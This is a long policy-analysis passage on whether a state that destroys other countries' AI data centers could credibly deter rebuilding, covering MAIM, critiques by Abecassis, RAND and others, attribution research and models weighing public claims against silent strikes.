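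The survey respondents were members of the public, who may react differently from a government that has just lost its data centers. They also had some doubt about the threat to begin with, so Chinese power could make it more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already highly believable, extra power may mainly make the promise less believable. An attacker that has just destroyed a country's chips, and admitted it, may well be in that position.

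A limit on compute makes the promise particularly hard to give. Cebul and colleagues quote Schelling on a coercer that tells someone to move back a mile and promises not to return "for the second mile". Schelling thought that only a long record of keeping such promises could make this one believable. But a cap on compute has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient, so the attacker would have to come back and demand further cuts. It could include a schedule of cuts in the original demand, but the pace of improvement is so uncertain that any schedule would be a guess. The attacker might do better to share control of the cap with the states that have to obey it, which would require talking to them.

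### An attacker that keeps its own chips

Now suppose the attacker destroys other countries' AI compute, keeps its own and forbids them to rebuild. It may see this as a limited demand about one dangerous technology. Biddle warns that the target may see the stakes differently, as North Vietnam did in the 1960s, when it made victory require more than the United States was willing to commit. A government that expects AI to decide which countries are powerful would be giving up its future independence by complying. In the model, its B is then closer to 30 than to 10.

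The rebuilding state would also have more reason to distrust the attacker as time passed. If the attacker's stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, it would be almost seven times as large after two years, while a state that complied would still have nothing. Cebul and colleagues note that a deal that shifts the balance of power this much is hard to enforce, because the side that gains can demand more later. The attacker might sincerely want only to prevent a catastrophe, but its successors would inherit the advantage.

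Pauly's account of Japan in 1941 is an uncomfortable parallel. The United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil and cut it off to restrain Japanese expansion. Japan's prime minister warned that a permanent embargo would gradually weaken the country's defenses. When Japanese diplomats offered concessions in late August, President Roosevelt added two conditions, then ten more in November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and attacked the United States, a much stronger country. Pauly concedes that no theory of coercion can fully explain that decision by a militaristic government. But a government could come to see AI chips as Japan saw oil, as something it cannot defend itself without.

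Other countries might resent the arrangement too. *Contra Schelling* argues that coercion by a dominant power has become less effective now that states depend on one another in overlapping ways and seldom form fixed camps. The attacker could try to share the benefits by giving everyone access to its AI, but that would do little to make the promise credible, because the attacker could cut off access whenever it liked.

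The enforcing state would have a better chance of persuading the target if it accepted the limits itself and let the target's inspectors into its own data centers. Yudkowsky's moratorium and MIRI's proposed agreement would both bind the states that enforce them, so those states could at least tell a state outside the agreement that they had already accepted the same terms.

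## Whether a threat to strike again would be believed

Before a second strike can destroy new hardware, the attacker has to notice that the owner is rebuilding. It also has to be able to hit the new site, although the owner now expects an attack, and it has to be willing to pay the cost again. If v, c and w are the probabilities of these three things, each assuming the ones before it, the chance that the owner loses a rebuilt site is

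s = v × c × w.

A believable threat is harder to produce than it sounds, because s is the product of three chances: that the attacker notices the site, is willing to strike it, and succeeds in destroying it. For a state that valued the forbidden compute at 10 and could build it for 3, denial needed s above 70 percent. If each of the three chances is 80 percent, s is only 51 percent, and each would have to be almost 90 percent for s to reach 70 percent. Even if everyone is certain that the attacker is willing, an 80 percent chance of noticing the site and an 80 percent chance of destroying it limit s to 64 percent.

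A public claim mainly affects willingness. It could make the other two probabilities worse, because an open threat gives a government more reason to hide and protect its new chips.

### Making a threat hard to abandon

Schelling distinguishes between threatening to fight at home and threatening to fight abroad. A government hardly needs to say that it will defend its own country, but it has to persuade others that it will fight abroad. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had recalculated whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a more deliberate choice. Bombing another country's new data center is fighting abroad, and the data center may not have harmed anyone yet, so its owner can reasonably hope that the attacker will reconsider and give it another chance.

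His remedy is for the threatener to give up some of its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy knows it will fight if attacked. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar when he moved many of his best soldiers to Quemoy, where evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult. For compute, the equivalent might be a treaty that obliges several allies to act, or standing orders to strike once construction passes a certain point. Either would make it harder for the attacker to back down, even after discovering a mistake. If its intelligence were poor, it could commit itself to bombing a harmless site, such as a weather service's computers.

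Making a threat can by itself change what the speaker will do. In October 1962 Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling thought this clashed with Kennedy's own policy of proportionate responses, but that the announcement itself must have made full-scale nuclear war somewhat more likely if a single missile had exploded.

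The political scientist James Fearon later distinguished two kinds of costly signal, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply to AI. A government ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a cost only if it breaks its word. The usual way is to make a public commitment, so that voters and other governments can hold it to account. Political scientists call the resulting damage audience costs. A government sinks costs when it pays now, whatever happens later. Mobilizing troops is expensive, so a government that does it shows that it cares about the dispute. (Mobilization also leaves the government better placed to fight, so it is more than a display.)

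Suppose, using made-up numbers, that stopping a new data center is worth 8 to the attacker, and that the rebuilding state thinks the attacker could lose anything from 0 to 20 by striking again, with every value equally likely. The attacker will strike if it would lose less than 8 by doing so, so the state puts the chance of another strike at 40 percent. If the attacker would also lose 6 by backing down after a public promise, it will strike if it would lose less than 14 by doing so, and the state's estimate rises to 70 percent.

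Money that the attacker has already spent on keeping aircraft nearby doesn't affect this comparison, because it is gone either way. It makes the threat more believable only if a bluffing attacker would not have spent it. But an attacker that believes new compute could lead to human extinction might spend a great deal on a bluff. Patell and Guest find the same difficulty with promises of restraint, because an aggressive state can gain by imitating a peaceful one, even at great expense, when the possible gains are enormous.

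A public claim makes it harder for the attacker to back down if it includes a promise to strike again, because everyone can then see whether the attacker keeps the promise. The threat's credibility also depends on how many governments are watching. Suppose the attacker would lose 12 by striking again and 8 by letting the site be rebuilt. An attacker thinking only of that site would leave it alone. But suppose nine other governments are watching, and inaction would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to build a site of its own, also at a loss of 8 to the attacker. Inaction then adds an expected loss of 7.2, for a total of 15.2, so the attacker does better to strike. The watching governments can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to believe the threat. After a private acknowledgement, only the government that received it would necessarily know that the attacker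 had backed down.

Audience costs may be small, however. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Voters might also be relieved if their president let an ultimatum lapse and avoided a war. An attacker that bluffed might lose standing with other governments, though some would object more if it bombed a second country.

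Patell and Guest point out that officials leave office or change their minds, whereas the standard theory of costly signals assumes their intentions are fixed. A ten-year ban on rebuilding would have to survive at least two American presidential elections.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most developed proposal for making such threats about AI is MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in early 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. MAIM concerns superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could resist, possibly not even a nuclear-armed one. If the country lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project whether or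 not they expect its makers to keep control, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race to build superintelligence.

The name MAIM plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAD each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM each side threatens to attack before the other finishes a destabilizing AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) instead compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, and adds that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Still, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, calls on the United States to make clear its position on rivals' destabilizing projects. Rivals would then know who was making the threat, even if they couldn't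 tell who was behind a particular act of sabotage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by Abecassis, describes an escalation ladder that would begin with covert sabotage and continue through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI projects to broader hostilities. At each step the rival would get another chance to stop, and the attacker would learn whether milder measures are enough. The last step would punish the rival as well as block its AI projects.

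Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs develop their successors without human researchers. He calls this an "intelligence recursion" and thinks it would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. Scientists who use AI to help with their own research would not cross the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss such limits, accept verification, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals would see the protection as a drastic escalation. Stability under MAIM depends on each side remaining able to damage the other's projects.

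A state could comply with MAIM while owning millions of chips, because the red line restricts only what it does with them, whereas a ban on rebuilding restricts the chips and data centers themselves. Criticisms of MAIM therefore don't all apply equally to a threat against rebuilding. Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence, and the last column of the table applies the same conditions to a ban.

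| Condition | Difficulty for MAIM, according to MIRI | A ban on rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | The line may be too close to superintelligence to leave time for a response | Training needs chips, but fewer as methods improve |
| The threatener can monitor the line | Foreign governments struggle to see a developer's progress | Large sites are easier to see than small ones |
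| The threatener can communicate it clearly | AI takes over research gradually | A number of chips is easy to state |
| The threatener is able to act | Sabotage probably only delays the project | The owner has had time to adapt |
| The threatener is willing to act | Open attacks risk escalation | The same risk returns with each new site |
| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | The gain may be world dominance | The gain is just as large if a rival has kept its chips |
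| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead leaders to take unusual risks | Its leaders have just suffered an attack |

### Seeing a forbidden project

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that nuclear deterrence had an unmistakable red line, because a government can usually see missiles coming and knows that it should respond. But AI development advances in steps too small to justify an attack, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous a system is even when they know it exists. Abecassis adds that developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and that further work after its main training can make it more capable.

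Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how a government could misjudge a rival's AI program by relying on what it can count. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or it might count the chips correctly and miss a new training method. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than its American competitors.

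Arnold also worries that progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to track, that developers may spread their work over many sites, and that spying can itself cause a crisis. A rival can't easily tell whether a spy is only reporting on its progress or also stealing its research. Each side might then strike early because it fears that the other is about to.

Abecassis argues that MAIM's answer to these problems is circular. Under the proposal, a government uses the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But the threat is weak if the government can't tell whether its rival has crossed the red line, and it needs inspections to find that out. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival values, which Abecassis compares to blackmail.

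Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws also influence behavior despite using imprecise words such as "reasonable". Governments can explain their limits in continuing talks, and if talks fail, a mild act of sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) would be useless.

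Vague threats can deter, but a rival's failure to attack the power grid is weak evidence of this. The rival may have had many other reasons to leave the grid alone, and Schelling thought people believe threats to retaliate for an attack on one's own country anyway. Vagueness also does more harm after a strike, when the government that was hit is deciding what it can rebuild without being struck again.

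A ban on rebuilding would avoid some of these problems, because analysts would only have to count data centers, not judge how capable the models inside them are. The circle is also weaker, because some construction is visible before any inspector arrives. The surprise over DeepSeek is still relevant, but for a different reason. Better training methods make smaller, less visible sites dangerous.

Telling permitted chips from forbidden ones would still be difficult. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and requires infrastructure that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector would need access to a country's military and commercial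 secrets to tell them apart. An attacker could avoid the problem by forbidding all AI chips, but then it would be asking for far more than it needs.

### Hitting a target that has adapted

Abecassis argues that sabotage would delay an AI project without preventing it. If an attacker interferes with a training run, the developers can resume from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the players for the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but Abecassis had not seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes stop AI development. Abecassis notes that these games are a small sample, and their results depend on what the organizers assumed about sabotage.

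RAND researchers are equally doubtful. Soon after MAIM was published, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr later restated this objection, among others, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

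Rehman and his co-authors also pointed out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or a rival destroys it, so even a believable threat might not deter. For the same reason, denial alone could stop a state that valued compute at 30 only if that state put the chance of losing a rebuilt site above 90 percent.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that advanced AI depends on a fragile supply chain and on data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Protecting them would take time and money that a developer in a race would rather spend on research. They also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It would slow the rival down, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its intentions if it refused to negotiate. They hope this would give governments some years to set up a more stable arrangement.

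Their point about the cost of protection is fairly convincing before any attack. After one, the owner knows that an unprotected site may not survive, so protection no longer looks like a waste of money. Other governments would draw the same conclusion. Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues describes how a state could make attacks on its AI projects look futile by strengthening its buildings, concealing sites and preparing for losses. Mazarr recommends similar measures for the whole United States. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict over AI by making AI infrastructure more resilient. If governments take this advice, threats to strike again will be less believable.

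The length of the delay depends on the kind of attack. Interrupting a training run may delay its developers by days or weeks. Destroying a large data center could delay them by two years, and an attacker that struck again every two years might keep the site permanently out of use. But openly destroying buildings is also much more likely to start a war, so the attacks a government would be most willing to repeat are probably the ones that achieve least.

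### Paying the cost every time

Wildeford and Delaney think the target could deter the threatener. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, in which the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage that preference by committing in advance to massive retaliation and by making its projects harder to find and damage.

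In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a country with AGI would gain only limited leverage over a properly armed nuclear power, which can respond to a threat against anything it values enough by raising the risk of nuclear war. This is a serious problem for a ban on rebuilding, because the countries with the most compute to replace include the United States and China, which would have nuclear weapons even if they lost their AI chips. A threat to bomb a small country's data centers repeatedly is easier to believe, but stopping that country from rebuilding would achieve less.

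Wildeford and Delaney note that governments currently regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They point out that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They also consider an attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence an act of aggression, which would make sabotaging it self-defense.

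Researchers at RAND worry more that governments would act out of fear than that they would be too timid to act. They warn that because nobody would know when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this tension comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They argue that an agreed ladder of responses gives governments options short of war.

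Mazarr disagrees about the race itself because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no country ever faces a sudden moment of defeat. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, keep up technically and make their societies more resilient. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, since it requires both sides to be ready to strike first, while MAD kept the peace because neither could gain by doing so.

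If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a government would rarely have a good reason to attack on any particular day. That makes MAIM less believable, but it matters less for a ban on rebuilding, because a new data center starts operating on a definite date that the attacker can use as a deadline, and the attacker has already used force once. The first strike doesn't prove that it would strike again, though, since it may have chosen to attack then because surprise made the attack less risky.

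Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimated in December 2025 how likely a successful MAIM threat is. Delaney assumed for simplicity that the United States is ahead and China is making the threat, and gave these probabilities:

- about 70 percent that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence while no other country has anything comparable;
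- about 60 percent, if so, that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months;
- about 60 percent, if both of those happen, that the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

Delaney's estimates together give about a 25 percent chance that China delays AI by at least six months and the United States then gives in. Delaney describes this as the chance that such threats and attacks will slow AI by at least six months, but the estimate for Chinese attacks already includes a delay of that length. On Delaney's figures, the chance of a six-month delay is therefore at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent.

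Delaney based these numbers on a review of the arguments, not on a set of past cases, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. Raising each probability to 80 percent doubles the result to 51 percent. The estimate that the United States will back down is the most relevant to rebuilding, because it concerns what a government does after an attack. Delaney supports it by arguing that the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Delaney also expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably agree to limit its own AI. A government would have less reason to give in if its attacker kept its own chips.

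### An earlier red line

Abecassis suggests drawing the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large numbers in data centers. A foreign government could observe these more easily than research inside a company, and it would have longer to respond. The aim would be to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM tries to stop it at a late stage. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that earlier limits might be needed if automated research turned out to be too close to superintelligence, and they think MAIM's verification measures could help enforce those limits.

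A ban on rebuilding is a red line of this kind, so Abecassis's suggestion supports the argument that a second threat would be credible. An attacker that watched for new chip factories would have years to confirm what it was seeing, warn the owner and gather allies, so it would not need to leave the decision to a commander with a few hours' notice. The slow start of construction would also give the owner many chances to stop before anyone used force.

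But a limit on chipmaking forbids much more than dangerous AI. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits, and a limit on factories could also affect phones and cars. Complying would therefore hurt the rebuilding state more, so the attacker would have to threaten it with something worse. Other countries would also find it harder to see bombing a half-built factory as self-defense, because years might pass before anyone could train a dangerous model on its chips. A limit on concentrated compute would spare more of the civilian economy, but the attacker would have less warning and more small sites to find.

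### From threats to inspections

A believable threat may not stay believable. If it had a 90 percent chance of staying believable through each year, it would have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years. The attacker's government could change, its rivals could improve their defenses, or a crisis elsewhere could occupy its forces. Delaney concludes that whether MAIM lasts depends on verification. A government that can't tell whether its rival is complying has an incentive to cheat first.

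Hendrycks and Khoja see threats as a way to get governments to accept inspectors. They doubt that wary rivals would agree to halt development unless someone could detect and stop violations, or that governments will build verification systems without pressure. They mention ways to check where chips are and to inspect data centers with the help of AI. Governments could rely on spies and the threat of sabotage at first, then replace them with inspections as these became available. Wildeford and Delaney, however, consider it an open question whether countries can make stable agreements about AI without near-perfect verification.

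Vaynman and Volpe propose an easier task than inspecting all AI. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. After a strike, manufacturers could build the difference into the replacement chips, but they would have to do it quickly, while under pressure to restore supply.

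Washington does not seem to have settled when it would carry out a threat to strike again. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The proposal does not commit the government to any action. CNAS also wants better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading AI systems, which a government would need for either a threat or a treaty.

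The report gives some reasons to doubt that either government would strike. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rivals, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. It also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI developers than to Silicon Valley, at least for now. The two countries might not agree on when one of them had reached it. CNAS recommends talks with China that include AGI, and thinks the prospects for them improved in May 2026, when the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

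An agreement would make the threat easier to carry out. If inspectors from several countries found a hall full of undeclared chips, the enforcing governments would not have to ask their voters and allies to trust a spy's report. Those governments would still need the threat, because inspectors can report a hidden data center but can't make its owner close it.

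## How a public claim changes the risk of retaliation

An attacker that wants a lasting halt has to convince other governments that it will strike again. Doing so publicly also tells the victim whom to retaliate against. The added risk of retaliation builds up in several steps, and the attacker could avoid some of them by staying silent or sending its message privately.

### From a claim to a reprisal

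A public claim removes doubt about who carried out the attack. The victim's leaders may already suspect the right country, but suspicion alone is a poor basis for retaliation. *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024) gives the example of the American destroyer USS Cole, which was rammed by a boat full of explosives in Yemen in 2000. The American government suspected al-Qaeda, but Presidents Clinton and Bush both decided not to retaliate because they couldn't establish responsibility with certainty. Allies also want proof. After unclaimed attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the United States blamed Iran, but Japan and Germany thought the evidence was too weak.

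A claim also humiliates the victim. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) gives the example of a professor who forbids outside reading in class. If a student glances at a phone, the professor can plausibly pretend not to notice, but a student who holds up a newspaper puts the professor's authority at stake. People feel humiliated mainly by insults they think are deliberate, and a government that announces it has burned another country's data centers leaves little doubt that the insult was deliberate.

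A public claim puts the victim's leaders under pressure at home. Opposition politicians can name the culprit and ask what the government is doing about it. Leaders can no longer say that they are still investigating, and restraint looks like submission. Troitskiy (2026) argues in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* that deniable attacks let the target comply inconspicuously. A public claim removes that option, so a government that would have quietly given up its chips might retaliate instead.

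### Carson's "Secret Wars"

Governments sometimes help their rivals avoid this sequence. The political scientist Austin Carson studied this in his 2018 book *Secret Wars*. During the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fight in the air war against the United States and its allies. American intelligence soon detected them, but Washington kept quiet, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020).

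Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they wanted to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Soviet pilots were shooting at theirs, many would have demanded a response against the Soviet Union itself. By staying silent, Washington also signalled to Moscow that it cared about keeping the war limited. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson argued that a government which exposes a rival's secret breach of a war's limits suggests that it doesn't much care about those limits. A government can still signal restraint by refusing to acknowledge an operation after journalists reveal it, as they did with American aid to Afghan rebels in the 1980s.

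Carson's book covers sixteen interventions in four wars, and John Schuessler, a reviewer, counts twelve that fit the theory in both outcome and process. But he notes that the major powers could tolerate losing these wars, and doubts that the same restraint would hold in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Jessica Weeks, another reviewer, points out that a democratic leader who hides a response, or the need for one, may look weak. Carson replies that leaders can combine a modest public response with a riskier secret one.

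AI compute may be closer to the Taiwan case than to the wars in the book, because a government that loses its chips may see its future independence at stake. The government also can't hide the loss from the companies whose data centers were destroyed. It can still decline to name a suspect, as long as the attacker doesn't claim responsibility first. Israel left Syria that option by staying silent after bombing a Syrian reactor in 2007.

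Carson limits the theory to sustained interventions in wars that could grow, and says other considerations often explain secrecy about isolated raids. A campaign of repeated strikes on new data centers would fit the theory better than a single night of bombing. Carson also warns of a moral hazard: an attacker that trusts its rivals to stay quiet may be more willing to attack.

### Experiments on denied and unclaimed attacks

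Bloch and McManus tested whether a denial reduces the public's demand for retaliation even when the evidence contradicts the denial. They told 954 Americans a fictional story in which ships sank two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and independent observers said the attacking ships looked Iranian. Half the participants then read that Iran claimed responsibility, and half read that it denied involvement. Average preference for escalation was nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale among those who read the denial than among those who read the claim. Support for an airstrike was 22 percent lower, and support for war was 19 percent lower.

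Doubt about who was responsible explained about 32 percent of the overall drop. Less concern about America's reputation explained 22 percent, and a weaker feeling of insult 10 percent. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qatar as the attacker and 477 participants, the effect was about 50 percent larger, probably because people found a denial from a friendlier country more plausible.

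A third experiment, with 492 people, produced the most worrying result for an attacker that hopes to hide. Its story added eyewitnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and press investigations, all implicating Iran. The effect of a denial shrank to less than a quarter of its original size and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

*The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) reports an experiment that found no effect. The researchers asked Americans about an explosion at a NATO base in Poland, with Russia as the likely culprit. Support for an airstrike or war was about the same whether Russia claimed the explosion or denied it. One possible reason is that Russia has nuclear weapons, so many people would oppose attacking it either way. Bloch and McManus expect denials to matter less when the attacker is strong enough to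 deter retaliation by other means.

Both pairs of researchers compared claims with denials, so their results are of little help in predicting reactions to an attacker that makes no statement. Bloch and McManus expect silence to calm people less than a denial, since the public may take it as a tacit admission. Experiments on certainty about who attacked are more relevant to a silent attacker. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024) had 2,025 Americans choose between responses to cyberattacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) gives an example in which intelligence agencies might be 70 percent sure that China carried out one attack and 40 percent sure that Britain carried out another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, although it also depended on who the suspect was. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock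 and Sukin (2023) found that the certainty and timing of attribution affected support for retaliation more than the scale of the attack did.

But victims can become certain without much evidence. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller told 402 Americans about a fictional bombing that killed or injured hundreds of people, with an invented terrorist group as the likely culprit. When nobody had claimed the attack, 34 percent confidently blamed the group if the bombing had happened abroad, and 51 percent did if it had happened in their own country, on the same evidence. Anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference. A real strike that wiped out a country's AI industry would presumably anger people more than reading about a fictional bombing did.

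*Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) reports how 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, responded after reading about a cyber or armed attack on American troops in Somalia. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. After a cyberattack, 40.7 percent of cadets chose a response that crossed a more serious threshold than the attack had, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from how escalation is defined. A cadet responding to a cyberattack can escalate by choosing an armed attack, but a cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army has nothing higher on the list to choose. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that deniable attacks are safer.

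In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran when Iran's army was the attacker, but only 7 percent did when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran. Deniability may therefore make some retaliation more likely while making a major war less likely. The experiment varied who attacked and how, not whether anyone claimed responsibility, so it is only indirect evidence about claims.

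### Retaliating against the wrong state

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a victim that has several suspects and imperfect evidence. Punishing the guilty state gives the victim a benefit y, between 0 and 1. Punishing an innocent one gives it y − 1, which is a loss. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, retaliating against it is worthwhile when

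y > 1 − β.

The benefit of retaliation therefore has to exceed the chance that the suspect is innocent.

To illustrate with the author's own numbers, suppose investigators put the chance that country A destroyed the chips at 60 percent, B at 30 percent and C at 10 percent. A victim with y = 0.25 does nothing, because no suspect reaches 75 percent. A victim with y = 0.45 retaliates against A and accepts a 40 percent chance that A is innocent. If C did it, A suffers the retaliation instead. A claim from C that raises the probability of its guilt to 95 percent would make retaliation against C worthwhile for almost any victim, but would also spare A.

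In 1998 the United States came close to retaliating against the wrong party. Its military discovered intruders in its networks, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A public claim of responsibility doesn't always prevent such mistakes, because the wrong party may make it. Sukin and Hedgecock note that Yemen's Houthi rebels, who are aligned with Iran, took credit for the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence of Iranian involvement.

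In the model, one aggressive state also makes the others more aggressive. The more often state A attacks, the more readily the victim blames A for any attack, so states B and C can attack with less risk of being blamed. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American officials, Russian hackers used North Korean internet addresses. A government that had publicly threatened to destroy AI data centers would be the obvious suspect whenever one was destroyed. It could face retaliation for other countries' strikes, and staying silent about its own strikes would do little to protect it.

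Better evidence about who carried out an attack can weaken deterrence. If American investigators discovered a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use, they might become less willing to respond to attacks that lacked it, and North Korea might then attack more often. Public claims could have a similar effect. If governments expected an alliance to announce every strike it made on forbidden data centers, they would be slower to blame it for an unannounced one, and the alliance could exploit this by leaving some strikes unannounced.

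Baliga and colleagues conclude that a victim that can commit in advance should promise to retaliate more after some attacks, but perhaps less after attacks whose origin is especially unclear. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, they warn that retaliating hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and starting a catastrophic conflict.

Two assumptions make the model less useful to an attacker that wants to stop the victim from rebuilding. The model assumes that attackers gain from the attack itself, whoever gets the blame, so it describes brute force better than coercion. It also assumes that the victim never loses by punishing the state that attacked it, which is doubtful when that state has nuclear weapons.

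### When a claim is worth the risk

One calculation compares how claiming a strike changes both the delay in rebuilding and the risk of retaliation. Its numbers are made up, except for the nine months it takes to replace the chips. A silent strike gains only those nine months, while a claimed threat with a 25 percent chance of breaking down each year lasts about 1/0.25 = 4 years on average. If the attacker stays silent, there is a 50 percent chance that investigators trace the strike and, if they do, a 20 percent chance that the victim retaliates, so the overall chance of retaliation is 10 percent. If the attacker claims the strike, the chance is 40 percent.

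Let V be the value to the attacker of one year's delay and H the harm that retaliation would do. Claiming is better than silence if

(4 − 0.75)V > (0.4 − 0.1)H,

or H < 10.8V. Claiming pays only if retaliation would do less than about 11 times as much harm as a year's delay is worth.

The result depends on how much silence reduces the risk of retaliation. The middle column of the table keeps the 20 percent chance of retaliation after a traced strike, compared with 40 percent after a claim. This may overstate the benefit of silence. In the experiment with the Iranian ships, a denial reduced support for an airstrike by only 22 percent. If the chance of retaliation fell by the same proportion, it would be 31 percent, as in the last column.

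| Chance that investigators trace a silent strike | Claiming pays if H/V is below (20% retaliation if traced) | Claiming pays if H/V is below (31% retaliation if traced) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 11 | 13 |
| 90% | 15 | 27 |
| 100% | 16 | 36 |

An attacker that expects investigators to identify it gives up little safety by claiming responsibility. If overwhelming evidence cut the benefit of denial to a quarter of that 22 percent, the bottom right figure would rise to about 150.

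The length of the delay matters just as much. If the claimed threat had a 50 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would last two years on average, and the original limit of 11 would fall to about 4. Enforcing the threat also adds risk. One further strike with its own 40 percent chance of retaliation would raise the total chance of retaliation to 64 percent and lower the original limit to 6.

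A private acknowledgement might be better than either a public claim or silence. Suppose it carries a 20 percent chance of retaliation and gains three years, which is less than a public claim gains because other countries don't hear the threat. It is then better than a public claim when H is above 5V, and better than silence when H is below 22.5V. The main danger is that the victim or a leaker makes it public.

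A democratic attacker would probably lose little support at home by not publicly claiming an attack. *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020) found in three survey experiments that Americans slightly prefer openness about covert action but care far more about whether it succeeds.

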